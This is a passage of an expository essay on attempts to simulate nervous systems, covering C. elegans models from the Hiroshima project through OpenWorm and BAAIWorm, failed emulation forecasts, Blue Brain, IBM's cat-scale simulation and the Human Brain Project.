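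Other groups have since mapped about ten individual worms, of both sexes and at several ages. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. The same neurons mostly touch each other in both animals, but they don't always form a synapse where they touch. Nobody knows yet how much these differences matter for a simulation.

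The worm's neurons are also hard to model. Only a few seem to spike, so the integrate-and-fire equation, with its threshold and reset, describes most of the nervous system poorly. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour directly, an experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach a fine glass electrode to the cell. This technique, patch clamping, is very precise, but it works on about three neurons at a time and only in a worm that can't move. Modellers have therefore had measured values for only a small part of the animal.

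### Early models and a genetic algorithm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991, and plans to model the complete animal followed later in the decade. In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for finished worm simulations and described what became of these plans in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. The NemaSys project at the University of Oregon was meant to include the body, all the senses, every neuron and every synapse, but Kaufman could not find a paper on the simulation. Another group started the Perfect C. elegans Project and released an initial report in 1998, when its simulation was still incomplete. Kaufman found nothing from the group after that.

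The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further. In 2005 it published two papers on a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. The team had White's wiring diagram but not the strengths of the connections, so they searched for those with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many random sets of strengths and tries each one in the simulated worm. It keeps the sets that give the most realistic retreat, mixes and alters them to make new ones, and repeats until the worm behaves as it should.

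Kaufman thought this was "kind of cheating". Many sets of connection strengths will make a simulated worm back away from a poke, and the algorithm stops when it finds one, with nothing to favour the set that real worms have. For this reason, *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023), a paper by more than 30 researchers, calls it essentially impossible to estimate how neurons affect each other from behaviour alone. The Hiroshima model used the worm's real wiring, but its connection strengths were invented. It reproduced the one response its makers had fitted, and they had little basis for trusting it on any other.

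### Two forecasts from 2011

Kaufman had expected to find at least one successful simulation. When he didn't, he became much more pessimistic about copying human brains. In *Looking At Progress On C. elegans* (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he wrote that whole-brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

In his blog version, he estimated that the worm would take 25 years in total, since people had been working on it for about 15 and he thought they would need another ten. He guessed that a worm takes about a hundredth of the discovery and invention that a human would, so a human should take 2,500 years at the same pace. Early successes might attract ten times the effort, which would cut this to 250 years. He left out improvements in computers and scanners because he thought they were advancing quickly anyway.

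The factor of 100 is the weak part of Kaufman's forecast. One reader compared the worm with the Human Genome Project, where progress was slow until researchers had the right methods and then very fast. Another suspected that most of the difficulty was in understanding what individual cells do, which is hard however many cells there are. On that view, the worm would be late but larger brains would follow soon after. Kaufman replied that methods for the worm would not carry over well, because it is transparent, is thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and learns little, though he admitted this wasn't strong evidence. He was pessimistic overall, but the ten years he allowed for the worm still ran out in 2021 before it had been emulated.

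David Dalrymple, who was starting a worm project at MIT, answered in the same thread with a much more confident forecast. He expected to finish in two or three years and said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. When a reader asked for probabilities, he gave 76% for a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014 and 99.8% by January 2020. Most of the remaining 0.2% was for the possibility that the worm was so hard it would take more than eight years. Another reader gave 90% odds that there would be no emulation by 2015.

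Both of Dalrymple's predictions failed. He had said that they probably suffered from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and that knowing about the fallacy didn't remove it. He also declined to write down a test for "complete" or "functional", since he was building the simulation to satisfy himself.

His diagnosis has held up much better than his predicted dates. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed. His project, Nemaload, was meant to recover the components by using optogenetics to stimulate individual neurons thousands of times in living worms and filming how the rest of the network responded. A statistical program would choose each next stimulation.

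Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload in 2012. According to a reader's comment on Kaufman's *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), he later said that with $1 million of seed money he would not have had to cancel it when he did. The tools were also new. Researchers first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005, and the calcium indicators that made recording from many neurons practical only arrived between 2013 and 2015.

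In October 2021 another member of LessWrong looked for a working simulation of the worm's behaviour and found none. Dalrymple replied that he still couldn't find any published experiment that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells, a combination he believed was necessary. He wasn't sure why Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT had not assigned other researchers to the idea soon after he stopped. His best guess was that such a project did not suit an academic career, although he thought one of the obstacles had eased since about 2018. By 2020 a PhD student in that laboratory, Michael Skuhersky, was working in the same direction.

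### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, by contrast, began with the model. On 1 January 2010 Giovanni Idili, an engineer, announced on Twitter that his new year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego, saw the message. By early 2011 the two had a team of volunteers and academics who worked publicly and shared their code.

David Hall, who had worked on the connectome data, advised against simulating the worm from existing datasets, according to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist working on brain scanning who told Kaufman about it. Hall thought too little was known about how the worm's neurons and synapses work, including whether many of the synapses excite or inhibit. Larson disagreed. He thought a simulation would give biologists a place to put each new measurement and show them which ones were missing. They could leave blank whether a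 synapse excites or inhibits and fill it in later.

OpenWorm has two main parts. The first, c302, builds a model of the nervous system from the connectome. Users can choose how detailed the neurons are, from integrate-and-fire points to multi-compartment cells with Hodgkin-Huxley-type ion channels. The second, Sibernetic, simulates the body. It represents the muscles, skin and surrounding liquid as many small particles that exert forces on each other, so the worm can bend and push against the water to swim. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe the aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They made the software modular so that others could replace any piece as better data became available.

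*OpenWorm* (2018), the team's overview of the project, reported that they had connected c302 to Sibernetic. Signals from the neurons contracted the muscles and moved the body, but the body sent no signals back, so bending it or pushing its nose into something had no effect on the neurons.

A real worm depends on that return path. To crawl towards food, it moves its head, senses whether the smell has become stronger and adjusts its course. With a one-way link, the model's neurons would behave the same way even if the worm were stuck or swimming in the wrong direction. OpenWorm's worm could make basic swimming movements, but it could not learn or navigate by smell or temperature.

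The team also lacked measurements. Experimenters had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team estimated many of the others from related channels in other species. Larson told CNN in 2015 that the project was only 20 to 30% of the way to where it needed to be. The *Asterisk* essay says that, for lack of data, the project made no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the next ten years. Hall's warning was basically right, though later modellers did find Larson's framework useful.

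In separate work on the feedback, Shlizerman and Kim (2019, *Dynamic Worm*) joined a 279-neuron model to muscles and a body, and made outside forces on the body change the neurons' activity. The model made typical crawling movements when they injected current into chosen neurons and pushed on the body.

### The Lego robot

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, connected a copy of the worm's network to a Lego robot. A sonar sensor replaced the nose, and the neurons that drive the muscles along the worm's two sides controlled a left and a right motor. The robot stopped when the sonar detected something ahead, and it moved forwards or backwards when someone triggered its touch sensors. Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* pointed out that nobody had programmed any instructions into the robot. Science Alert went further and said that researchers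 had uploaded a worm.

Kaufman looked at how Busbice had set the connections, and each appeared to have a weight of either +1 or −1. He couldn't tell how Busbice knew which connections should be negative. His best guess was that the signs came from the Hiroshima project, where a genetic algorithm had picked them because they worked.

The robot's behaviour isn't strong evidence for the model either. Almost any small robot will stop at walls and back away if its sensor is connected to two motors through a few links with the right positive or negative signs. The robot's model neurons also fired at a threshold, while most of the worm's real neurons don't fire.

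Kaufman also objected that worms learn, a point that applies to every worm model of the time. A worm that finds food at a certain temperature, for example, will look for that temperature later. It doesn't grow new neurons to do this, so the change must happen in its existing neurons and their connections. A model with fixed weights can't change in this way. Nobody had read the weights from a particular animal either, so it made no sense to say that a particular worm had been uploaded.

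He proposed a test for a real upload. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same signal, then scan and simulate worms from both groups. If each simulated worm responds as its original did, the scan has captured something the animal learned. Ideally, the simulated worms could also learn something new. Nobody has come close enough to try this test.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

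Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton eventually did much of what Dalrymple had proposed. His team first had to engineer a suitable worm, because the standard light-sensitive proteins and calcium indicators respond to overlapping colours, so the light used to watch neurons can also activate them. Their strain, described in *TWISP* (2024), combines a protein that responds to purple light with an indicator the team can watch without activating that protein. Its neurons also carry coloured labels that help the experimenter identify them.

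For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues kept 113 of these worms awake but immobile under a microscope for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at a single neuron for a third to half a second and filmed the calcium in the other neurons of the head. Because the labels identify the same neuron in different animals, they could combine the recordings into one table. It covers 23,433 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a possible responder, about two thirds of all pairs in the head.

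In 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. A separate test identified pairs that reliably did not respond, and many pairs passed neither test. About 11% of the reliable responses were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, since suppression is visible only when a neuron is already active.

In many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse, stimulating one produced no response in the other. This alone is weak evidence about how well the wiring predicts responses, because a signal can also travel through other neurons, and the different routes may cancel out. The team therefore built a model of the network to predict the combined effect of all the routes. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts, used gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made the usual assumptions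 about timing. Then they stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of the real worms.

The wiring had some predictive value, as pairs with a large response in the model tended to have larger real responses. Over all the pairs, however, the agreement was poor. Randi and colleagues found that the wiring-based model had an R² below 0, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time.

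Next they let a fitting procedure choose whatever strength and sign worked best for each wired connection, without adding any new connections. The match got better but was still poor. This is the result that changes the diagnosis. In 2014 Kaufman had described the problem as one of unread weights and thresholds, and many people still think of it that way. If the weights were all that was missing, the best possible ones should have come much closer. (The fit relied on some simplifying assumptions, which may account for part of the gap.)

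Randi and colleagues used the responses measured in their atlas to predict which neurons tend to be active together when nobody is stimulating the worm. These predictions were more accurate than any they could make from the synapse counts or from the wiring-based model.

These data have limitations. The engineered worms are unhealthy and crawl at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so their signals may differ from those of ordinary worms. They were also held still. The response between the same pair of neurons often varied from trial to trial, and sometimes even changed sign. Randi and colleagues suspect that this variation reflects the worm's internal state and recent history, as well as differences between individuals. If they are right, a single number for each connection would not be enough, however accurately it was measured.

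### Signals outside the wiring

Part of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides and other modulators, which don't need a synapse to reach their targets. Neurons release them from small packets called dense-core vesicles.

Randi and colleagues tested this with 18 mutant worms that lack a working *unc-31* gene and so have trouble releasing the contents of these packets. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than those of normal worms, though still not well. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms, all three responded strongly when the laser hit RID, but in the mutants the responses shrank or disappeared. The three types also have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

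The team then searched the whole atlas and found 53 pairs that respond reliably in normal worms and reliably fail to respond in the mutants. They consider this a lower limit, because many neurons probably use both synapses and peptides. Neuropeptides in these pairs acted about as fast as the other connections, some in under a second, although biologists usually think of them as slow background signals.

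Peptides can even reverse the effect of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. A modeller who knew only about the glutamate would reasonably give the connection a negative sign, which is the same mistake as the wrong sign in the three-neuron animal.

Other biologists have been mapping this second network directly. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors that might detect them. Isabel Beets and her colleagues tested which peptides activate which receptors and found 461 matching pairs. Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and her colleagues combined such matches with data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor to map which neurons could signal to each other without a synapse. This map has its own hubs. One of them, a neuron type called AVD, also appeared often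 among the 53 pairs in Randi's atlas, which is encouraging because the two groups used different methods.

A map like this shows which signals are possible, but not how much peptide a neuron releases, when it releases it, how far the peptide travels or how strongly the receiving cell reacts. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no simulation of the worm accounted for neuropeptides.

It's also hard to say how far the lesson extends to other animals. A peptide can drift across a worm's head very quickly because the head is tiny. Mammals also have neuropeptides and receptors for them, but Randi and colleagues note that the signals may be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain.

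### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, is the most complete attempt so far to simulate the worm's neurons, body and surroundings together. The team started from OpenWorm's neuron shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, so Larson's idea of a framework for others to fill in did work. They also made the simulation a closed loop, in which the worm senses the concentration of a food signal at its head, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the movement changes what it senses next. The simulated worm zigzags towards the food, as real worms do.

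The description by Zanichelli and colleagues makes it possible to separate what came from measurements and what the team had to fit or guess.

| Part of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | The connectome |
| Neuron shapes | Anatomical data, through OpenWorm |
| Electrical behaviour of five neurons | Checked against patch-clamp recordings |
| Electrical behaviour of the other 131 | Carried over from neurons with similar functions |
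| Strength and sign of connections | Fitted to reproduce recorded brain activity |
| Neuropeptides | Left out |
| Learning | Not modelled |

BAAIWorm models neurons in great detail, dividing each into many compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and including 14 types of ion channel. But it has only 136 neurons, about 45% of the worm's total, which is well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain".

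The team fitted the connections by comparing how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together in the model and in recordings of real worms. They did not require each connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) to match what is known about the neuron's transmitter. The final mean squared error was 0.076, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.28 per pair on a scale from −1 to 1. The likeness is reasonable but not close, and because the team fitted the connections to recorded activity, the error doesn't show how well the model predicts new activity. Very different connections could produce the same correlations, just as they could produce the same response to a poke in the Hiroshima model.

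The team also found that removing the model's synapses, its gap junctions or the branches of its neurons disrupted the network's activity and made it hard for the simulated worm to move forwards. The model's behaviour therefore depends on those parts, unlike that of a program that plays back a recorded crawl. The experiment doesn't show that the parts do the same job in a real worm. To test that, somebody would have to stimulate single neurons in the model and compare the responses with measurements like Randi's.

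At least one group has now made that comparison for a smaller network. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) covers a core set of the neurons that control whether the worm moves forwards or backwards. The group stimulated these neurons one at a time in the model, measured how far each of the others moved from its resting level, and compared the results with the same part of Randi's atlas. They also found that the undisturbed network settles into a state that favours forward movement, consistent with earlier evidence about the real network. OpenWorm also plans to use Randi's atlas, which the *Master Reference List* in its current design documents names as the main data for one stage of validation. The list also gives sources for a neuropeptide layer and for the transmitter at every synapse.

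Other groups skip the biology and train networks to predict the worm's recorded activity from its recent past.

### Proposals to measure the whole nervous system

Haspel and colleagues think biologists can now collect the missing data, and they want to collect all of it. They compare the worm's nervous system to a microprocessor, which an engineer can simulate from a list of its transistors, the connections between them and a rule for how each transistor's output depends on its inputs. Biologists have a list of the worm's neurons and their connections, but they lack the rule for each neuron, which Haspel and colleagues call its input-output function. The proposal is to find it by stimulating the neurons that feed into each neuron, singly and in combination, while recording that neuron's response.

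The rule would include everything that affects the neuron's output, whether it arrives through a synapse or as a drifting peptide, and it could change with the worm's internal state. It would not require knowing the details of the ion channels. Haspel and colleagues would then combine the rules in a single model, connect it to a simulated body and require it to reproduce the worm's behaviour under many conditions, including stimuli and disturbances. They also want it to reproduce the differences between worms. Meeting this standard would be much harder than getting a model to crawl or back away from a poke.

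The plan would take a long time because it calls for stimulating neurons in combination. At Randi's pace of one stimulation every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the 302 neurons once would take two and a half hours. Testing all 45,451 pairs would take about 380 hours, and testing all of the roughly 4.5 million groups of three would take more than four years without a break. These figures allow for no repeats, but Randi's results suggest that every measurement needs many, with the worm in different internal states. Experimenters would therefore have to test a small, well-chosen share of the combinations, which Dalrymple's statistical program for picking the next disturbance was meant to select.

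No single worm could undergo all the experiments, so the data would have to come from many animals. Haspel and colleagues believe this will work because the neurons have the same identities and largely the same functions in every worm. That is an assumption, and there is reason to doubt it because synapses vary between worms. A model that averages many worms might not behave like any of them. The *Asterisk* essay also calls for recordings from thousands of individuals, from which a machine-learning method would derive equations for each neuron and connection. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* recommends collecting data from many animals but also running several kinds of experiment on the same one, which would at least show how much an averaged model differs from an individual animal.

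Recordings of the worm's neurons are still limited. The largest set from freely moving worms that Zanichelli and colleagues describe comes from Atanas and colleagues, who recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 animals for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping the connectomes of 100 worms to measure how much they vary, making one map detailed enough to show every gap junction, and setting up a dedicated institute, which Larson had also wanted in 2021. They also report that Haspel's programme is based on the assumption that it will need thousands of hours of experiments. When Zanichelli and colleagues published in September 2025, the programme's backers had not released a budget, and no organisation of the kind the paper recommends existed for the worm.

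## Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, 2005–2023

People who modelled the roundworm had a complete wiring diagram but few measurements of its neurons. By contrast, the laboratory of Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, had spent years recording from neurons in slices of rat brain, so he knew a good deal about how each kind behaves electrically. But nobody had mapped the connections in any sizeable piece of a mammal's cortex, the outer sheet of the brain.

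In 2005 Henry Markram launched Blue Brain, a project to build a mammalian brain in software. Its first partner was IBM, nicknamed Big Blue. According to the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published in Scientific American, IBM wanted to show off Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and signed an agreement with EPFL to simulate the brain on it.

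Markram's team had no map of the wiring to copy, so they generated it from statistics. They measured which types of neuron the tissue contains, how common each type is and how its branches spread, and then had software build a piece of brain with the same proportions. The result resembled real tissue statistically but did not reproduce the wiring of any particular brain.

Two pieces of cortex built this way have different wiring, and neither matches the wiring of a real rat. This may not matter for studying how cortex works in general, but it rules out copying an individual. What a particular rat has learned presumably lies in the details that make its connections different from other rats', and the statistics leave those details out. The result also cannot be an emulation in the roadmap's strict sense, because there is no original brain whose states it could match.

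### How Blue Brain built a piece of rat cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described the method in full. The team chose the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hind leg in two-week-old rats and worked in six steps.

1. They sorted neurons by shape. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices and stained them, but only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They ended up with 55 types. Slicing cuts branches off, so software regrew the missing ends, then made extra copies of each neuron with slightly different angles and lengths.
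2. They gave the neurons electrical behaviour. Tests on more than 3,900 cells showed 11 firing patterns, which combined with the shapes into 207 types. Each model neuron had many compartments and up to 13 kinds of ion channel, with equations of the Hodgkin-Huxley type. A search program adjusted the amount of each channel until the spikes had the right height, width and rate. The team then gave the models new inputs and kept the 40% or so that still behaved like real cells.
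3. They filled a volume. The block is about 2 millimetres tall and 0.4 across, or 0.29 cubic millimetres. The team counted cells in stained tissue to find the density, which gave about 31,000 neurons. Software placed them at random within the correct layers and picked a suitable shape for each position.
4. They inferred the synapses from where branches touch. Axons came close enough to other neurons' dendrites to form a synapse in about 636 million places, and real neurons use only a small share of such contacts. Connected neurons usually share several synapses, so the software deleted pairs with too few contacts. It also deleted contacts at random until their spacing along the axons was realistic. About 36.5 million were left, or 6%.
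5. They set the strength of each synapse. The 55 shapes can form 1,941 kinds of connection, and for the vast majority nobody had measured the strength. The team filled the gaps with averages for broad groups, such as all excitatory synapses onto inhibitory cells. For ten kinds of connection that they had not used to set these averages, the model's responses correlated with the measured ones at 0.6, where 1 would be perfect.
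6. They ran the block on a supercomputer and compared its activity with experiments.

The sign of each synapse, which caused so much trouble in the worm, was one of the easier parts, because experts can usually tell from a cortical neuron's type whether it excites or inhibits. The weak steps are the fourth and fifth, which use a rule or an average in place of measurements that were far too numerous to make.

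### What the 2015 model reproduced

The best result concerns calcium, and it counts for more than the other matches because Markram and colleagues ran the simulation before the experiment. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has, and calcium makes synapses more likely to release their transmitter. At the high level, the simulated tissue fired in slow bursts, about one a second, much as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium to roughly the level in a living animal, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly, out of step with each other. They then lowered the calcium in real slices, recording with 60 electrodes, and saw the same change.

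The team also tried to reproduce experiments on living animals without changing any of the model's settings. To simulate the flick of a whisker, they activated 60 of the fibres that carry touch signals into the cortex. As in real rats, most of the neurons that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first. However, too few of the model's neurons became quieter after the touch. In another experiment, some neurons in the living cortex fired when the surrounding neurons did, while others fired independently. The model had both kinds, but somewhat too many of the first.

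These comparisons are loose, because the whisker experiment used anaesthetised adults and a different part of the cortex, while the model represents the hind-leg area of a very young rat. The claim of no tuning also needs qualifying, since Markram and colleagues ran these tests close to the calcium level at which the tissue switches between its two patterns. They report that the effects they looked for in living animals appear only there. They used about 1.25 millimolar, a little above the 0.9 to 1.1 they cite for living brains. That level was a reasonable choice, but the matches depended on it.

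The team could not test the model on most of what cortex does. They estimated that about 80% of the synapses on the block's neurons (147 million of 184 million) come from cells outside it. The simulation left out nearly all of these synapses, and the team injected a steady current into each neuron to bring it close to firing. They also failed to reproduce the slow switching between active and silent states that occurs in living cortex, and suspected that this switching needs input from other regions or neuromodulators.

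Markram and colleagues also could not check the wiring connection by connection, because no one had a map of that tissue. A separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million synapses for the same volume, close to their total of 184 million. That is encouraging, but many different wiring diagrams have the same total. They list gap junctions, neuromodulators, plasticity and all non-neuronal cells among the things they left out. The simulated block also had no body to control and nothing to learn, so there was no behaviour to compare with a rat's.

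### Markram's ten years

Markram had started making forecasts long before this. In *Out of the Blue*, a profile for Seed magazine, Lehrer (2008) quoted him on the project's first column, a small block of cortex: "The column has been built and it runs." Markram said the remaining task was to scale it up. Lehrer also reported his prediction that in ten years the computer "will be talking to us".

Markram made his famous forecast in *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), a talk at the TED Global conference in Oxford in July 2009. He opened by saying that his mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said his team had spent the past four years on a proof of concept, which modelled a small part of the rodent brain, and was now scaling it up. At the end, he hoped he had at least partly convinced the audience that "it is not impossible to build a brain".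 He then said, "We can do it within 10 years," and promised that, if the team succeeded, "we will send to TED, in 10 years, a hologram to talk to you."

Fildes's BBC report, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, quotes Markram as saying "a human brain", but the transcript of his talk has only "a brain". The difference hardly matters, since he had named the human brain as his goal in the first minute. He allowed for failure by saying "if we do succeed", but a brain that can talk to an audience is a far stronger promise than a large network that runs.

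Markram thought it would scale because he saw the cortex as about a million small modules, which, he says in the talk, evolution duplicated until the skull ran out of room. If that is right, building one module correctly is most of the intellectual work, and the rest takes bigger computers. The 2015 paper gives this view little support. The hind-leg area has no visible columns, so he and his colleagues had to choose their own convention for the width of their block. They set it at the point where adding more neurons around the edge no longer made the dendrites in the middle denser. Even if the cortex does consist of repeated modules, the rest of the brain is built quite differently.

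His ten-year goal also required the model to grow much faster than hardware was expected to improve. He told the audience that each neuron needed roughly a laptop's worth of computing and that his machine was equivalent to 10,000 laptops, enough for about 10,000 neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, or 8.6 million times as many. To reach that number in ten years, he would have had to double the size of the model about every five months. The fastest hardware trend in the 2008 roadmap gives about a 500-fold improvement in that period. His laboratory had also spent 15 years by then studying the cortex, mostly in rats, to collect the data for one small block of it.

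### IBM's cat-scale simulation

In November 2009 researchers at IBM's Almaden laboratory, led by Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation of about 1.6 billion neurons, more than a cat's cortex contains. The work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA paid several teams to develop brain-inspired electronics, and was unconnected to Blue Brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that the paper describing the simulation won the Gordon Bell prize, an award for high-performance computing.

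Markram, furious, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters, calling the announcement a scam and reminding him that Modha had already claimed to have simulated a mouse brain. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reports that he ranked IBM's model below an ant's brain. His technical objection was that the network consisted of point neurons, with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses, according to the New York Times, as relayed in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

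Modha had not quite made the claim that Markram attacked. Before the announcement he had said that the simulation didn't match a cat's brain in function, and according to IEEE Spectrum he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying it was "cat-SCALE", not a cat brain. His team had shown that they could spread one enormous network over 147,000 processors and 144 terabytes of memory so evenly that the workloads differed by only 0.3%. This was an impressive piece of engineering, whether or not the network resembled an animal's brain.

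"Cat-scale" was therefore accurate but misleading, because most people assume a model with as many neurons as a cat is something like a cat. The number of neurons determines very little about what a network does. A billion copies of the three-neuron animal, all with the wrong sign on the relay neuron, would form a huge network in which every animal darts when it should freeze. On the seven scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use, IBM's simulation did well on size and poorly on most of the others.

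Markram was right about this, but the argument also applies to his own work. As Seung points out, anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and more elaborate equations don't change that. Blue Brain's neurons were far more realistic than IBM's, which had only a cell body, according to a 2010 article in Scientific American. But neither team had the wiring of the brain in question, a cat's for IBM and a rat's for Markram, and both simulations ran much slower than real time. IBM's was ahead of the block that Markram published six years later in one respect, because Modha's network, according to Seung, included a rule for changing the strength of its connections with activity.

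Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, drew the same distinction about the plan to run a human-scale network on Germany's JUPITER machine. He said that a simulation can be as large as a brain without being a simulation of the brain.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's next and much larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two winners of a two-year contest for exceptionally large research grants. The grant was worth about a billion euros over ten years. The plan was to combine what neuroscientists knew about the brain into a single simulation of a human one, which computer scientists would use to design new kinds of chips and robots, and doctors would use to study brain diseases. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported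 that many neuroscientists were in an uproar over the idea, and that the size of the budget added to their anger because research funding was already difficult.

The dispute became public in July 2014, when more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter. Several hundred others later signed it. Markram's management had just drawn up a plan for the next phase that dropped much of the work on cognition (how people perceive, remember and decide) from the core of the project. The signatories thought the project had become too narrow and ran a serious risk of failing. They asked for an independent review of its science and management, and said they would boycott the project's calls for partners if they didn't get one.

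A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, agreed with much of this in its report of March 2015. By then the project's governing board had voted to dissolve the executive committee of three men, including Markram, that had run it. Researchers on cognition rejoined the project, and in 2016 Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at Jülich, became scientific director. The new leaders stopped treating a simulated human brain as the goal and concentrated on tools and data that other laboratories could use. Markram continued Blue Brain, which had its own Swiss funding.

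The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 and cost about €600 million, roughly two thirds of it from the European Union. It produced EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data and run simulation software, and a detailed atlas of the regions of the human brain. It also helped to develop two large machines with brain-inspired chips, in Manchester and Heidelberg. Doctors in France were testing personalised brain models to help plan epilepsy surgery. These models treat each patch of tissue as a single unit, so they are close to the coarsest level in the roadmap's table and far from simulating every neuron.

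Markram's forecast came due in July 2019 and failed by a wide margin. Nobody had a working model of a human brain or of a complete rat brain. The largest Blue Brain model that Schons mentions has 4.2 million neurons. He says this is less than a tenth of a rat's brain, but by his own round figures (70 million neurons in a mouse and three times as many in a rat) it is about 2%. The human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons as that model.

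### Whether more data would have saved it

Some critics think Markram was wrong about more than the date, though a defender could say that his method was right and only the date was wrong. Before the 2015 paper, Seung complained mainly that Blue Brain lacked a clear criterion of success. Asking whether anyone can tell the simulation from the real thing is a good final test, but it doesn't show along the way whether the work is heading in the right direction.

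He also objected to the wiring. Blue Brain followed Peters' rule, the idea that neurons connect more or less by chance wherever their branches meet, and experimenters had already found exceptions. The 2015 paper partly answers this, since the software no longer relied on chance alone at each contact. An electron microscope study published that year found that connected neurons share more synapses than a simple version of Peters' rule predicts, and Markram and colleagues got similar results when they ran the same analysis on their model. The wiring was still statistical, though, and Seung argues persuasively that this matters more in a large brain than in a small one. The worm's 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so almost every neuron needs its own model. A human brain has vastly more neurons than types, so most of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's would be in the connections,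 which Blue Brain had to generate statistically.

The most general criticism came in 2019 from Klaus Stiefel and Daniel Brooks, who asked in the journal *Biological Theory* why no whole-brain simulation had succeeded. They gave four reasons. Projects of this kind usually test no clear hypothesis. Their models have far too many unknown values, even for the worm and the few dozen neurons that drive a crab's stomach, which biologists have studied for decades. Brains are organised on several levels, from molecules to whole regions, and methods suited to one level may explain little about another. An animal's brain is also adapted to a particular way of life, so a brain simulated without a body or surroundings has no task to perform.

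The calcium experiment is an exception to the first point. Blue Brain's whole strategy depends on the second. Markram and colleagues believed they didn't have to measure every value, because different kinds of data constrain each other, and they had some success with this. Published counts of neurons in the rat cortex varied between 40,000 and 80,000 per cubic millimetre. All were too low to account for the number of synapses, so the team counted again and got about 109,000. Similarly, the model suggested that earlier experiments had underestimated the strength of excitatory synapses about threefold and of inhibitory ones about twofold.

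Such checks work well for averages but are much less useful for finding out which neuron connects to which, and how strongly, in an animal that has learned something. The worm results support this, since even a model with the actual wiring and the best-fitting connection strengths agreed poorly with what the neurons did. A statistical model of a mammal's brain is built from less information, although the comparison isn't exact, because individual neurons probably matter less in a large brain than in the worm's nervous system of 302 neurons.

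Defenders of both projects usually argue that the tools, atlases and data were the real product. Schons takes roughly this view of Blue Brain, crediting it with useful tools and data but noting that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Tangermann says more bluntly that the Human Brain Project largely fell flat. The defence has some force, because Markram and colleagues put their neuron models, measurements and software online, and anyone can reuse them without believing in the larger plan. Finding that a dozen published cell counts were wrong is also a contribution.

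But these benefits come mostly from building one small block carefully, and they don't justify the promise to scale it up. Markram and colleagues also simulated pieces of cortex of different sizes, the largest with about three times as many of the thin columns of cells that make up the original block. They saw no new kinds of activity once the network had reached the original block's size of 31,000 neurons.

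## Simulating a whole living cell, 2012–2026

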